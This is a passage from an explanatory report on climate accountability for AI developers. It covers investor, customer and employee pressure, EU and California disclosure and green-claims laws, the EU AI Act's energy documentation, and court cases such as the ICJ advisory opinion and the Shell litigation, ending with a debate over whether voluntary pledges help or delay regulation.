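Investors could put more pressure on companies than a standard-setter could, because companies need their money. But Raimonde and Maxwell found in August 2026 that many investors had become quiet about climate, even as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares without having published any emissions figures. A few years earlier, investors would have objected, and even ExxonMobil has long produced a sustainability report. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders control most of the voting power, so shareholders who objected could not win a vote without them.

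Customers have a practical reason to question AI developers about emissions, because the AI services they buy count toward their own scope 3 emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises them to ask each developer how much electricity it uses per token and in which region it runs their requests. The region matters because the carbon intensity of electricity varies more than fivefold within the United States. According to the paper, developers also have a commercial reason to answer. Outside benchmarks can overstate the energy needed to run a model by 4 to 20 times, so real figures would often lower a customer's estimated footprint.

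This pressure applies to emissions per token. A bank that moves its chatbot to a cleaner region lowers its own footprint, but the developer can run someone else's work on the old servers. Customers have little reason to ask about the developer's total emissions.

Pressure from employees appears to have worked at least once. In 2019 thousands of Amazon staff signed an open letter asking for a climate plan, and more than 1,500 said they would walk out on 20 September. Amazon announced its Climate Pledge on 19 September. The timing doesn't prove that the planned walkout caused the pledge, but the company evidently wanted to make its announcement first. In 2020 Amazon fired two of the organisers. More than 1,000 employees signed another letter in November 2025, this time about the company's AI expansion, but it achieved less. The target Amazon set a year later doesn't limit its total emissions.

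Kunkel and colleagues argue that even a pledge made for marketing can give staff something to hold their employer to. They think commitments by whole professions or industries would work better than those of single companies, because there is a limit to what one company can do alone. Staff have the most influence when they are hard to replace, as leading AI researchers are, but few of these researchers have campaigned on emissions.

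### Consumer law on green claims

Since 27 September 2026, a European Union directive has banned companies from telling consumers that a product is "carbon neutral" if the claim depends on offsets. A company that advertises an environmental goal, such as net zero by 2030, must have a detailed, realistic public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. The rules apply to any company that markets to consumers in the EU, so they cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

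Courts had begun to rule against such claims under older laws. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court stopped Apple from advertising a watch as carbon neutral, because the claim relied on plantation land in Paraguay, and the leases on most of that land ran only to 2029. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by saying it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 while it expanded oil and gas production. The TotalEnergies case is the closer parallel for an AI developer that advertises a net-zero date while signing contracts for gas power.

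Even so, the law regulates only what companies say. TotalEnergies had to take down the statements but could go on producing gas, and Microsoft could comply by keeping "carbon negative by 2030" out of its European advertising. The new rules largely don't cover reports written for investors. If a developer has no climate target, a consumer court has no promise to examine. The directive may even encourage other developers to stay silent, though it should also make the remaining promises more believable.

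### Disclosure laws

Other laws require companies to report whether or not they have promised anything. As of December 2026, the main ones that reach AI developers are:

| Law | Current state | Developers covered | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 253 | First reports were due on 10 November 2026 | US companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in California, including the four large companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | Publish scope 1 and 2 emissions |
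| EU sustainability reporting | Narrowed in early 2026; non-EU groups first report in 2029 | Non-EU groups with over €450 million in EU sales and a large EU subsidiary or branch | Publish material emissions, including scope 3, and any targets |
| EU data-centre reporting | In force since 2024 | Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Report energy, water and renewable power to an EU database |
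| EU AI Act | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with an exemption for many open models | Document energy use for regulators |

None of the four tells a developer to emit less.

#### California

SB 253 matters most for developers that had published nothing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers about 2,500 companies, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) notes that the detailed regulation took effect only on 12 October 2026, four weeks before the deadline.

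The first filings may contain little emissions data. According to ISS-Corporate's *California SB 253 Update*, a company that was neither collecting this data nor planning to in December 2024 can submit a signed statement instead of figures this year. The law also caps penalties at $500,000 a year, a trivial sum for any company large enough to fall under it.

On 9 November, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judges let scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead because it consists of facts about a company's own operations that investors can use. They found the scope 3 requirement, which was due to start in 2027, likely unconstitutional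 because it concerns "diffuse third-party conduct".

For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, the ruling removes the most important part of the law. The court's reasoning also fits them badly, because the court treated their suppliers like a retailer's. A retailer may have thousands of suppliers it barely knows, but a developer rents its servers under contracts worth billions from a handful of companies that already meter their electricity.

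The ruling may also weaken pressure from customers, since a Californian company that does not have to report its scope 3 emissions has less reason to ask about the emissions from the AI services it uses.

California had argued that reporting would help stop companies from misleading the public about their climate efforts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found too little evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead the public in this way. They added that lobbying against climate laws while using green branding is not inherently misleading, although the UN expert group would fail a company for doing it.

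The ruling is preliminary, and the losing side can seek further review. A lower court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the scope 3 requirement. If it can't, companies could be freed from reporting scope 1 and 2 emissions too.

Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's air regulator, told Marketplace she hopes published data will pressure companies to clean up. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for voluntary targets. The appeals court credited studies in which mandatory scope 1 and 2 reporting led to emissions cuts of about 7% to 8%. An 8% cut would more than cancel the 7% rise in Amazon's scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2025. But Microsoft's location-based electricity emissions grew by 21% in a year, and growth at that rate would offset the same cut in about five months.

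#### The European Union

In early 2026 the EU limited its sustainability reporting rules, which once looked like the strictest in the world, to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. This exempted most of the companies originally covered. The rules probably still cover the large American developers, but their first group-wide reports are not due until 2029, one year before most of the pledges end.

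The same package removed a potentially stronger duty from a separate EU law on supply chains, which would have required the largest companies to adopt a climate transition plan and put it into effect. Under the remaining rules, a company has to describe its plan only if it has one.

The data-centre rules apply to the operator of a building, so Google reports on its own sites and Anthropic's landlords report on theirs. The database gives regulators the energy use, water use and renewable share of each site, but the public sees only totals for countries and the EU, so outsiders can't use it to check a particular company's pledge.

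The AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI models. It requires developers to document a general-purpose model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the amount of computing used if they have no measurements. They must give the figure to the EU's AI Office or a national regulator on request, but don't have to publish it. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The energy figure wouldn't show whether the power came from wind or gas.

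Kunkel and her co-authors want the EU to go further and give the public access to climate data on AI, including indirect emissions. They point out that the Act's risk categories don't cover environmental harm from how people use a model, for example to find more oil.

One older European law, the EU's emissions trading system, does limit emissions. Power plants have to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of allowances shrinks over time. If a new data centre in Frankfurt causes a gas plant to run more, the plant's owner has to buy allowances that someone else then can't use. The cap applies whether or not the data centre's owner has a climate pledge. The United States has no national equivalent, and most of the developers' new gas plants are there.

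### What courts have ordered

In principle, courts are the strongest of these pressures because they can order a company to change what it does. No court has yet ordered an AI developer to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and the NAACP's case against xAI is about air permits.

#### The World Court's opinion

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found unanimously that international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can breach that duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies within its jurisdiction.

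The duty comes partly from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, so the United States still has it after leaving the Paris Agreement. But the opinion is advisory, and another country would struggle to bring the United States before the court because Washington no longer accepts the court's general jurisdiction. The opinion partly answers the objection that Goal 13 is only for governments, not AI developers, because governments' responsibilities include regulating companies.

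The environmental law group ClientEarth and the research organisation Leitmotiv are trying to apply this thinking to a company, and have filed a complaint about OpenAI with the UN Human Rights Council's independent experts. Nowak and van Veen (2026) explain the groups' case in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*. They compare Leitmotiv's estimate that OpenAI will cause 116 Mt of additional carbon dioxide emissions between 2026 and 2030, a five-year total, with the combined emissions of Norway and Ireland in a single year. The estimate averages 23 Mt a year, a little more than Microsoft's total market-based emissions for fiscal 2025.

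The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding in themselves, though Nowak and van Veen also describe them as legal standards that bind corporations. The experts can write to OpenAI and publish their views, but they can't order it to do anything. A favourable opinion might still help a later lawsuit, as the two groups intend. If OpenAI thinks 116 Mt is wrong, it could publish its own figure.

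#### The Shell case

Dutch courts have come closest to enforcing a company's share of the Paris goals. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, partly because climate change threatens human rights, but declined to set a percentage.

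For scopes 1 and 2, the judges found that Shell was already on course for a similar cut under its own target. For scope 3, they saw no scientific consensus on what percentage cut a single company must make. They also doubted that an order would help the climate, since Shell's customers could buy the same fuel from someone else.

Milieudefensie (2026), the environmental group that sued, says that Shell already has a duty to reduce its emissions, while Shell stresses that the lower court rejected all of the group's claims; both are correct. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026. It is billed as the first such case in any country's top court, according to Clark's *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* (2026). Shell argues that lawmakers should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*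 (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has meanwhile filed a second suit, over Shell's plans to produce more gas, according to NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026).

A German appeals court took a similar position in May 2025. It held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for climate damage abroad, but dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the power company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too small.

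The Shell judgment would give an AI developer some good arguments. No pathway sets a specific cut for Google, and if a court limited Google's computing, customers could rent from a competitor. The part about scopes 1 and 2 is less favorable, because Shell escaped an order there by having a target and meeting it, and a developer with new gas turbines and no target couldn't make that defense. But a Dutch judgment doesn't bind American courts, and the developers with the largest emissions are all American.

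### Do pledges prepare the way for laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary pledges say that some companies have to act before the law requires it. Companies that promise cuts create a market for clean power and carbon removal, and they work out how to measure emissions, so governments can later write what works into law.

The history of emissions accounting supports the case for voluntary pledges. Linklaters notes that SB 253 requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol, so California took its method from a voluntary standard that companies had used for two decades. Microsoft, which already published its emissions, signed a letter supporting the bill in 2023. A company that already reports has little to lose if its competitors must report too. The four large companies' nearly 150 GW of clean-power contracts are further evidence that pledges can build markets. The evidence that pledges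 reduce emissions is much weaker, since neither Dietz and Hastreiter nor Sun and her co-authors found a clear overall reduction.

Critics say that pledges take the pressure off governments. They argue that a politician who can point to a promise of net zero by 2030 has less reason to require action, and that by the time the promise fails, the power plants are already running. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is a small example. One reason the judges gave against mandatory scope 3 reporting was that California could rely on less burdensome alternatives, such as voluntary reporting. The possibility of voluntary action helped defeat a law, even though most companies that disclose nothing had already had years to report voluntarily.

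It is much harder to show that pledges have delayed limits on emissions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission abandoned its national disclosure rule in 2025 after a change of government, and the EU narrowed its rules to reduce costs for business. Climate pledges explain neither decision well. Companies without pledges also benefited from both, so if Google had promised nothing, the laws might have been the same and there might have been less clean power.

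Governments have still kept adding voluntary schemes. According to LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), the UN climate talks in November 2026 produced a "clean AI pledge" in the same week as an estimate that the 400 largest American data centres emit more in a year than Denmark.

The two sides disagree less about what would work. Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that reduction targets become more credible where companies face a significant carbon price, because they have to pay for the emissions they didn't cut. xAI's permanent turbines in Southaven could emit 2.5 to 3.8 Mt a year, which at $50 a tonne would cost $125 million to $190 million, at least 250 times the maximum penalty under SB 253. Kunkel and her co-authors warn that existing carbon prices are too low to change how companies use AI, and that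 developers could move their computing to countries without a carbon price. They propose extending carbon border charges to the emissions from making hardware and running digital services abroad.

The Ninth Circuit left direct regulation of emissions open to California. It found the state's companion law on climate-risk reports likely unconstitutional, partly because regulating emissions directly would be a less restrictive way to reduce them.
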